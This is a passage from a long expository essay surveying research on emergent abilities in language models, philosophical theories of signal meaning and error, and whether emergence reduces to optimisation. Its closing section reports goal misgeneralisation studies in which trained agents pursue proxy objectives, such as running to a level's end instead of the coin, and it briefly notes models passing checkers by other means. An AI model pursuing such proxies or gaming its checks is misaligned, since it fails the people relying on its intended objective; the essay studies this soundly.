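Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *L* tokens is right with probability *p*ᴸ. For five tokens, this gives:

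| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

A researcher who scores only whole answers would see an ability appear between the first row and the second, but the average number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement on each token.

The size of the test matters too. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time produces a correct five-token answer about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 1,000 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, even the small models scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

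Three-digit addition fits this explanation fairly well. If the answer has three digits and each is right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The largest model also has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next one, so models of intermediate size might have scored somewhere in between. The independence assumption is false, since a mistake in carrying affects more than one digit, but Schaeffer and colleagues use it only as an approximation.

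They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. This supports their explanation, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use these scores.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact success is often what matters. In his example, 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. He accepted that a smooth score would be valuable if it could predict when exact success would come, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He added that some jumps remain under smoother scores. When models transliterated from the phonetic alphabet, for instance, even the curve of prediction error on the answers bent sharply at a certain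 model size.

Wei's point about forecasting is stronger, because even a smooth curve can be hard to forecast from. If a forecaster expects a model to get 98% of tokens right and it actually gets 99%, the forecast success rate for getting a 100-token answer entirely right is 13%, while the true rate is 37%.

To predict scores on multiple-choice tests, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but also raises a wrong option from 1% to 5%. It now chooses the wrong option. On a test of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose closely with training compute (a correlation above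 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, the correlation was this strong for only about 40%. The Brier score, a continuous measure based on the squared errors of the probabilities, did not solve the problem.

### Thresholds in the prediction error

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining error instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same scores whenever they had the same error. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as the error fell. On the other four (exam questions and mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the error fell to about 2.2,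 and then rose. An error of 2.2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 11%.

The threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The Brier score, for which lower is better, had already begun to improve above the threshold, but a model can improve this score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

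Once researchers know a threshold, they can use a scaling law to estimate when another model trained on the same text will reach it. But to find the threshold this way, they need a model that has already passed it. They also can't apply the value of 2.2 to models trained on other text, because some text is easier to predict.

Even for abilities without a threshold, the relationship between error and test scores is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The details of a test can change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which offered more answer choices and differed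 in other ways.

### Forecasts from smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast an ability before any of their models had it. Their method relies on the fact that a model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining error than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt. They describe the score as

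score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − error, 0)

The score stays at the chance level *B* until the error falls below the threshold *E*, then rises linearly as the error falls further. Fine-tuning on more examples raises *E*, so weaker models can score above chance. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how *E* changed, and extrapolated the trend back to the few examples in a prompt.

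Researchers used only models with 3 billion parameters to forecast when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to beat chance on four tests. They measured the thresholds in prediction error, and all four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the more advanced small models to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. For a broad set of exam questions, they could forecast the threshold using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

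These were forecasts of results that already existed, so they are a weaker test than predictions about an untrained model. Snell and colleagues did make one prediction about an untrained model, for a set of hard programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16% on these problems. They estimated that a model in the same series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they had no model of that size to test. They also note that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, in cases where the smaller models already had some success.

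Nobody knows why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that would otherwise come later in pretraining, or it might bring out something already present in the model. The same uncertainty applies to reinforcement learning.

### Luck in the training run

Two models of the same size can also differ in ability by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common score jumped. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

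Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump somewhere, but luck will largely determine where. The jump in the individual scores is real, but a forecaster could predict the gradual rise in the chance of success. Some changes were sharper, as in one set of models where the first successful runs appeared at three layers.

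This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' result that models with the same error have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still relies on that correspondence for models trained on the same data, citing later work that extended it to different architectures. Both results could be right if the correspondence holds for most abilities but fails for a single ability near its threshold, where a few training runs would not show how much the outcome depends on luck.

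Lourie and colleagues also found that even the scaling law for prediction error is easy to miss in small models. They had to choose settings such as the step size for each model. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law, and they needed 256 combinations to estimate it accurately.

Other researchers have recently looked for warning signs during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities appear sharply when a model learns the attention patterns that the task needs, at a time that varies with the random start. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an earlier pattern to forecast a later one, the induction head, which depends on another head that records which token came before. Howe tracked when this first head formed in 30 small transformers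 with identical settings. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training error ranked the models equally well, but typically only 50 steps ahead.

Howe then designed an artificial language in which the first head was useful on its own. In all ten runs where he had blocked the later ability, the simple warning sign still predicted it. A stricter rule that required several parts of the mechanism to be present gave no false alarms. Researchers can write such a rule only because they already know how induction works, and they don't have that knowledge for most abilities of large models.

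Forecasts based on pretraining also leave out the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this training can change test scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. All these methods forecast only abilities that someone has thought to test, so they cannot predict an ability that nobody has named. Users might discover such an ability only after a model's release.

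### Predictable but unspecified

Whether an ability improves smoothly, whether anyone could have forecast it and whether anyone specified it are separate questions. Four examples show how the answers can differ:

| Example | Smooth improvement? | Forecast possible? | Ability specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likely next event in a story, in Du and colleagues' models | Yes | Yes, from the trend | No |
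| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Not under exact-match scoring | Not from the smaller models' scores alone | Not in the objective |
| Induction in Howe's small transformers | No | Yes, from the earlier head | Not in the objective |
| Modular addition in a small transformer | No | Researchers could not predict the timing | Yes, as the training task |

In 2022, Wei and colleagues conflated two of these questions when they called some tasks unpredictable in the sense that pretraining did not explicitly include them. In his later reply, Wei lists difficulty of prediction and lack of specification separately.

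Predicting an ability is different from specifying it. Snell and colleagues specified the task for small models, by fine-tuning them on it, to forecast what larger models would do without that training. An accurate forecast does not mean that anyone specified the ability in the larger models. Similarly, the urn theorem predicts the code in Lewis's game, but that does not mean anyone specified the code.

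A jump doesn't show that an ability was unspecified, either. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They deliberately included questions of the kind they would test. When these made up 10% of the mixture, the scores from the 80 runs still split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above chance.

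The origin claim therefore depends on what the objective and the training text already contained, not on whether the jumps are real or an effect of scoring. Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims about abilities models were not trained for assume that the models are not relying on memorised text or other shortcuts, which nobody has conclusively verified.

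## When does learned structure count as meaning?

A language model could add numbers without memorised answers or shortcuts and still mean nothing by "777". In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning, which helps explain why. Smoke has natural meaning because it shows that there is a fire. If it comes from a fog machine, the error is in the observer's inference. The sentence "there is a fire" has non-natural meaning and can itself be false. A learned code is at least like smoke, because an observer can use it to find out something else, but to have content it must also be able to be wrong.

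### How much a signal tells the receiver

Skyrms rejects Grice's distinction and tries to explain content with information theory alone. For each state of the world, he measures how much a signal changes the state's probability:

log₂ (probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state without it)

The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the signal's informational content. In a perfect code for two equally likely states, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 1, so the first number is log₂ 2, or 1. It lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/2 to 0. Logarithms fall without limit as a probability approaches zero, so Skyrms writes the second number as −∞:

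content of A = ⟨1, −∞⟩

content of B = ⟨−∞, 1⟩

The average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities after the signal, gives the amount of information, which here is one bit.

A code that is still forming also has informational content. After the urn learners first succeed, in state 1 with signal A, the sender uses A two-thirds of the time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. Signal A then raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 4/7. Its content is about ⟨0.19, −0.22⟩, and it carries about 0.015 bits.

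For Skyrms, a signal must rule out at least one state to have content that we could put into a sentence. That content is that one of the remaining states is the actual one. In the perfect code, the content of A is "state 1". In the half-formed code, A carries information but has no content of this kind.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how the probabilities have changed. Suppose one forecast raises the chance of rain from 1% to 10%, and another from 40% to 80%. The first scores higher for rain on Skyrms's measure (3.3 against 1), but the second is a better reason to take an umbrella. Godfrey-Smith suggests that content could instead be the list of probabilities after the signal, which is ⟨1, 0⟩ for A in the perfect code. A signal's distance from the truth would then be the negative logarithm of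 the probability it leaves for the actual state. Pretraining uses the same formula, apart from the base of the logarithm, to score a language model's prediction of a token. The formula measures how accurate a signal is, but it doesn't settle what would make one false.

### Making room for false signals

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and they sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. Most people would call this a mistake, but Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can be false on Skyrms's account. A signal rules out a state only if the sender never uses it in that state. A false signal would have to rule out the actual state, which is impossible because the sender is using it in that state. On this account, the monkey's call is therefore true and means "leopard or cheetah".

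We could relax the rule and count a state as ruled out when the signal makes it very unlikely, say below 1%. Birch resists this for reasons he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. One is that a signal that means A and means B should also mean "A and B". If A and B are independent and the signal makes each 99% probable, the chance that both are true is only about 98%, which is below the threshold.

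For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation whenever it raises the probability of a state that is not actual or lowers the probability of the one that is. He calls this deception when it happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In one of his games with three equally likely states, the sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2. The receiver responds with an act that earns the sender 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew the exact state, he would choose an act that earned him 10 and the sender 2. The signal raises the probability of state 2 even when state 1 is actual, so Skyrms counts it as deceptive. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever it is sent, so the sender is withholding information rather than lying.

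Birch's repair is to read a signal's content from the nearest equilibrium at which each state has its own signal. In the mixed outcome of a costly begging game, like the one with the hungry and well-fed chicks, needy senders always ask for help and some healthy ones do too. The request rules out neither state, so on Skyrms's account it has no content. At the nearest fully honest equilibrium, only needy senders would ask. The request therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy sender makes it.

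Defining meaning by the nearest perfect code can give odd results. In the code that gets stuck at two-thirds, the sender uses A for states 1 and 2 and either B or C for state 3. Suppose the sender chooses C 99% of the time in state 3, and the receiver nearly always answers A with act 1. The smallest change that would make this code perfect is to use B for state 2. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) point out in *Propositional content in signals* that on Birch's account B then means state 2, even though the sender uses it only in state 3.

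One proposal is to determine a signal's meaning from situations in which sender and receiver share an interest. Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. A *Photinus* female who is ready to mate has the same interest as the male she attracts, so the flash gets its meaning from her use of it and is false when a predator sends it. The proposal works even if false signals are very common, but it doesn't assign any meaning if sender and receiver never share an interest.

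Birch admits to another difficulty that he can't solve. Under the theory, whether a call is true depends on how someone has divided the world into states. If a biologist lists leopards and cheetahs as separate states, the vervets' call is sometimes false, but if she lists "large cat" as one state, the same call is always true.

### Meaning and the history of success

Teleosemantics makes room for error in another way, by basing content on function and function on history. Hearts make noise as well as pumping blood, but natural selection favoured them because they pumped, so pumping is their function. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it, and a signal can fail in a similar way. Several of these theories allow functions to come from learning as well as natural selection, so on those theories reinforcement in an urn can also give a signal a function.

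Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that he defined indication strictly, so that one thing indicates another only if, under the prevailing conditions, the first never occurs without the second. For example, a ringing doorbell no longer indicates a visitor once squirrels start to ring it too. Dretske's theory allows for mistakes after learning but hardly any during it, because a state can't acquire the function of indicating something it has never indicated. The theory therefore fits the urn learners poorly, since their sender uses both signals in both states of the world from the start.

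Ruth Millikan's theory allows a signal to have meaning without being perfectly reliable. The meaning depends on what had to be true on the past occasions when the response of the signal's consumer, which is the receiver in Lewis's game, helped it survive. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger, no matter how many splashes are false alarms.

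Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turn this idea into a calculation. Their "functional content" exists only if the code is at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to at least some signals. For each signal, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the baseline, which is the average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always performs the act that is best for him overall.
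2. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, work out how far the payoff exceeds the baseline. If the two agents' gains differ, take the smaller one. If either agent does no better than the baseline, the state counts as zero.
3. Multiply each gain by the probability of the state given the signal, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

In the perfect two-state code, the baseline is 1/2. Signal A occurs only in state 1, where it yields 1, so its functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "state 1". In the code that gets stuck at two-thirds, the baseline is 1/3. If the receiver responds to A with acts 1 and 2 equally often, A yields 1/2 in each of the first two states, so both states are part of its content. If he performs act 1 nine times in ten, A yields only 0.1 in state 2, which is below the baseline. A then means "state 1", although the sender uses it just as often in state 2.

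The method also identifies lies. In another example, males advertise their quality to females with a costly signal. A female's payoff is 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and some low-quality males send the signal, and females accept half of the males that signal.

| Signal | Informational content | Functional content |
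|---|---|---|
| A in the perfect two-state code | State 1 | State 1 |
| A in the stuck code, acts 1 and 2 equally often | State 1 or 2 | State 1 or 2 |
| A in the stuck code, act 1 nine times in ten | State 1 or 2 | State 1 |
| The males' costly signal | Rules out neither state | High-quality male |

Only matings with high-quality males leave both parties better off than the baseline, so only those matings help explain why females respond to the signal. The signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she doesn't.

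Awkwardly, some signals have no functional content even though they match the states perfectly. In certain games with costly signals, both agents do worse at an honest equilibrium than they would without signals, so no state counts toward functional content. Shea and colleagues suggest that a different baseline might solve this problem. They claim only that their two kinds of content may be simple relatives or precursors of the meaning found in language and thought.

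In *Communication before communicative intentions*, Armstrong (2021) sets a stricter standard for communication between minds. The signals must be able to misrepresent the world, and the animals must control them flexibly, according to what they expect and prefer. Bacteria that exchange chemicals by reflex would fail the second requirement even if their signals could be false.

### Flies, food or small dark things

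A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the philosophers' simplified version of the case, nearly all such things in its pond are flies. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that teleosemantics can't settle whether the frog's visual state represents flies or small dark things, because if the small dark things were flies, snapping at small dark things was as good for frogs as snapping at flies.

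The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. But this doesn't settle the case of the frog, because both properties of the fly played a causal part. The frog detected the fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and the frog survived because the fly was food.

Teleosemantic theories therefore need a further rule, and they disagree about which. Millikan chooses the condition that made the response useful, so the state means "frog food". Karen Neander chooses the property that the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrients, so on her theory the state means "something small, dark and moving". The two rules disagree about when the frog makes a mistake:

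| The frog snaps at | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark and moving" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark pellet rolling past | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, as a counterexample to Millikan's theory. A mutation lets some of these colour-blind animals see red, and they enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state means roughly "fewer snorf this way", and Millikan accepts this. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, "red". She also argues that it suits the science of vision, which explains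 how animals detect visible features before anything hidden behind them. But hers is a theory of perception, and it would need a large extension to cover thoughts about the future, because future events can't cause present thoughts.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, none of which has won general agreement. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, said that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as precise as the content we assume thoughts have.

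In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini broadened this criticism. They argued that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together, so there is no fact about which of them it favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article replies that properties with different effects, such as having a heart and having kidneys, can play different parts in the history of selection. It adds that if two properties have exactly the same effects, as having three sides and having three angles arguably do, they may be a single property that we think of in two ways.

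The first part of the reply is convincing, though it can be hard to find out which property mattered in the distant past. This is easier to test in neural networks, because researchers can separate properties that coincided in training. Bouchacourt and Baroni's test with random noise, for instance, separated "a beaver" from "any difference between two inputs", and the result favoured the second. A semantically consistent code, in which similar inputs tend to share a message, does not settle the matter either, because consistency concerns how the sender groups inputs, not what would make a message false.

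The frog example also raises a more general worry that selection produces signals about usefulness rather than about the world. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* examines a model of this by Donald Hoffman and colleagues. In Martínez's illustration, bananas turn from green to yellow to black and are most nutritious when yellow. An animal must choose among three bananas using four signals. The best code that keeps the colours in order earns an average of 0.48, while one that groups very green bananas with very black ones earns 0.67. From the higher-scoring code, the animal can learn how nutritious a banana is but not what colour it is.

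Martínez replies that this depends on the signal having only one use. If the best act also depends on something the sender doesn't know, she can't work out in advance what will be useful. The most successful code then gives the receiver a good deal of information about the colour itself, which he can combine with whatever else he knows. Internal states that serve many purposes are therefore better candidates for having content about the world than states that trigger a single response.

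### What the appeal to history costs

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But he has no history of learning and no ancestors on whom selection could have acted. If content depends on a history of learning or selection, then his words and thoughts are at first about nothing.

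Many philosophers find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes their view that Swampman's states obviously have content and that any theory that denies it is mistaken. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the theory is about what content really is, and that everyday judgements may be a poor guide to this, just as being able to recognise water didn't tell people what it was made of.

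The same problem arises for the urn learners. Suppose a factory accident fills each of one pair's urns with a thousand balls, all of the right colour. The pair behaves exactly like one that learned the code over many rounds. Its signals carry the same information, but they have no functional content until reinforcement begins to maintain the code. An observer can predict the next round from the contents of the urns alone, but needs their history to explain why the code exists and which uses of it are errors. Teleosemantics is designed to answer those two questions, and the Swampman case shows that it can't also treat meaning as a matter of how a system works at present.

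### Words learned from other words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually answers in place of one of them. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say, because it has never encountered the things the words stand for.

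This prediction has not held up for language models, which now answer such questions easily, having learned from vastly more text than the octopus overheard. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. On Bender and Koller's view, training on text supplies knowledge of which words go together, and even a perfect imitation would rest only on that knowledge. Their appeal to intentions is the weaker part of the argument. Armstrong argues that vervets' communication involves their minds but not the complicated intentions Grice required, which concern how the audience will recognise what the speaker is trying to do. This doesn't show that language models mean anything, since Armstrong still requires mental states and flexible control.

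Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, rather than from a link to objects. For example, knowing what "uncle" means is largely knowing how it relates to "brother", "parent" and "child". A model can learn such relations from text, and researchers would have to look for them in its internal states rather than in its objective or its data. Swampman is no problem for this theory, because he has all the same internal relations as Davidson from the start.

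However, the relations among the board states inside Othello-GPT can't determine which corner a given state stands for, because rotating the board by 180 degrees changes neither the rules nor the starting position. Only the state's connection to the move tokens can determine that, and those tokens stand for particular squares because of how people label the board.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss this kind of outside connection in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word's reference depends on its history in a community, not on what the speaker knows. Someone who has only overheard the name "Peano" and wrongly thinks he was a composer still refers to the mathematician. The words in a language model's training text have such a history too, so the model's words may refer to the same things as ours. On this view, pretraining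 connects the model to a practice in which words already refer, rather than creating reference from scratch.

It is hard to say what counts as joining the practice. If an ant's trail happened to spell "Peano", it would refer to nobody. A language model differs from the ant because it produces the name as a result of how people have used it, but this is also true of a photocopier. Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, also required a speaker to intend to use the name as others do, which brings back the dispute about intentions. Inheritance also helps less with new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald pointed out in 2024 that a model can refer to something new by making up a name that nobody has used before.

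In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to the model's internal states, arguing that a state can be about the world if it carries information about the world and has acquired the function of doing so. Training with human feedback can supply such functions, because people reward answers for being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining can also supply them, in limited domains. Training on images is neither necessary nor enough, since a picture is just another input unless the system has acquired the function of using it to track something.

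Pretraining corrects a network without selecting among its attempts, so under a theory that requires selection, pretraining would not give it any functions. Broader accounts allow it to have them. Justin Garson counts it as selection if some structures last and others don't, even if nothing reproduces. Larry Wright proposed that something has a function if it is there because of what it does. The rotation method for addition fits this formula, since it is in the network because it lowers the error. But Wright's original formula is too broad. He conceded that it gives a function even to a man's grip on an electrified pole, when the grip lets through the current that stops him from letting go.

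If pretraining does supply functions, the frog's problem applies to models too. A state that helps a model to complete "The capital of France is" could be about France or about what people write about France. In most texts, what people write matches the facts. But if most texts that explain summer wrongly said that the Earth is closest to the sun at that time of year, the model would predict best by favouring that explanation, so its success would depend on what people write. With human feedback, success depends on what the raters believe or like.

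Othello-GPT is a better case for content about something beyond the text, because the legal moves in its training games depended on the board. When researchers changed the model's internal state for one disc, it predicted moves for the altered position instead of the real one, much as a person who had misread the board would. Even so, a network that confuses boards with the same legal moves may represent only "a board that allows these moves".

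Reinforcement with checkable answers narrows the choice further. If a program rewards the answer "777" to 412 + 365 and rejects every other number, the answer succeeds because it is the correct sum, no matter how often people write something else. This gives the model's states a function tied to arithmetic, if the program checks correctly and the model has not found another way to pass.

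## Is "emergence" only another name for optimisation?

A checking program that rewards correct sums can make a language model better at addition. Someone could accept this and still object to the word "emerged" on three grounds. The redundancy objection is that "trained" already covers everything worth knowing. The hidden specification objection is that the result was in the payoffs or the data from the start. The emptiness objection is that "emergence" fits every possible outcome and so explains none.

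### Is it enough to call an ability "trained"?

Krakauer and colleagues come close to making the redundancy objection. They observe that people often replace "emergence" with words such as "trained", "evolved" or "engineered" when describing systems that learn or evolve, and they see a reason for this. A fluid can flow without anyone arranging its molecules, because the molecules are alike and obey the same few laws. Training adjusts every weight of a network individually, so it could copy the order in the data into the weights piece by piece. In the extreme case, the network would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its environment and no simplified model of it.

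They also consider whether text works as a programming language, so that training on it "programs" a model to do arithmetic. In their view, a sudden jump in scores would not make such an ability emergent, because a program can also fail until its last loop is written.

They still accept that some evolved and learned systems show emergence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near the group. Evolution produced these habits, but together they allow the flock to avoid an obstacle as a unit, and a few variables that describe the whole flock are enough to predict its movement. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues ask for internal variables of this kind, which would explain and predict a model's behaviour without reference to individual weights. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold. The small transformer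 that learned addition modulo 113 makes a good test case:

| Condition | Modular addition network |
|---|---|
| New organisation appears as the number of components grows | Unknown, since this was one network of fixed size |
| Organisation changes rapidly | Partly, since accuracy jumped but the method built up gradually |
| The system uses a compressed representation | Yes, five frequencies in place of thousands of memorised sums |
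| The system finds new building blocks for encoding regularities | Yes, sines and cosines |
| Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Unknown, since the new sums were of the same kind |

This network can solve new sums only after it learns the rotation method, but "trained on addition" describes it equally well before and after. Neither that phrase nor "emergent" captures this important difference, but a description of the method does.

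Krakauer and colleagues also want the higher-level variables to have effects of their own. They cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned context-dependent associations between symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, that allowed them to infer the context. People could also form this pattern within minutes after someone explained the task, so in this case a change in what they understood reorganised the activity of their neurons.

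Othello-GPT's internal board may be a variable of this kind, but Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the network uses it. That seems too harsh, because changing one disc on the internal board changed the predicted moves to match. Their more serious doubt is that the network may work out the board with a large collection of local rules, which would be a less compact method than the word "model" suggests.

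### Was the result there from the start?

A compact higher-level description isn't enough to establish emergence, because even a pocket calculator has one. Engineers specified what the calculator does, and the hidden specification objection is that a modeller or a body of text has done the same for the learner.

In signalling games, we can measure how much the payoffs determine in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. With two states, there are 16 pairs of fixed rules, so picking out one pair takes four bits. Two of the pairs are perfect codes, so the payoffs determine three of the four bits and the history of play determines the last one. With eight states, eight signals and eight acts, each agent has 8⁸ possible rules, so there are 2⁴⁸ pairs, of which 8! = 40,320 are perfect codes. The payoffs then determine about 33 of the 48 bits,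 and history determines the remaining 15 or so.

By this measure, the critic is right about most of the result. Counting the other things the modeller supplies, such as a sender who never confuses the states, would strengthen the critic's case. The critic can also argue that the remaining bits are trivial, because it makes no difference which signal goes with which state.

Sometimes, however, the history of learning determines how well the system works. Urn learners with three states can end up with a code that works only two-thirds of the time. The payoffs for that game favour a perfect code, so they can't explain the imperfect one alone. We also need to know how early successes strengthened some habits before others could form.

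It is harder to measure how much a language model's training text determines what the model learns. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker the case for emergence becomes. This is a good reason for caution about calling an ability emergent when people demonstrate it at length in writing. But a network doesn't necessarily learn a regularity that is present in its data. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, a transformer predicted orbits that were all generated by Newton's law, yet it didn't recover the law. One-layer transformers don't form induction heads, although deeper models trained on the same text do. In both cases, what the network learned depended on the network itself as well as on the data.

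### The agent that ran past the coin

The objective and the data can also leave open a choice between solutions that work equally well in training but lead to different behaviour later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

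In these levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different objective from the one used in training. The word "goal" describes the agent's behaviour and need not imply that it thinks about where to go. Under the formal definition, the agent's reward in the new setting must be low, and its path must be more probable if it is pursuing some objective than if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a test in a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's former location was classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised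 a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07.

Because the coin used to be next to the wall, the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the network that estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest values when the agent was next to the wall. A single training process with one reward had therefore produced different substitutes for "get the coin" in two parts of the same system.

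Chance determines which code forms in Lewis's game, but the agents in these experiments behaved the same way from different random starts, so the outcome evidently reflects a bias in how such networks learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. They suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute when it is simpler than the intended objective or brings success more often.

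A substitute does not have to fit the training levels perfectly. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned rewards only for opening the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

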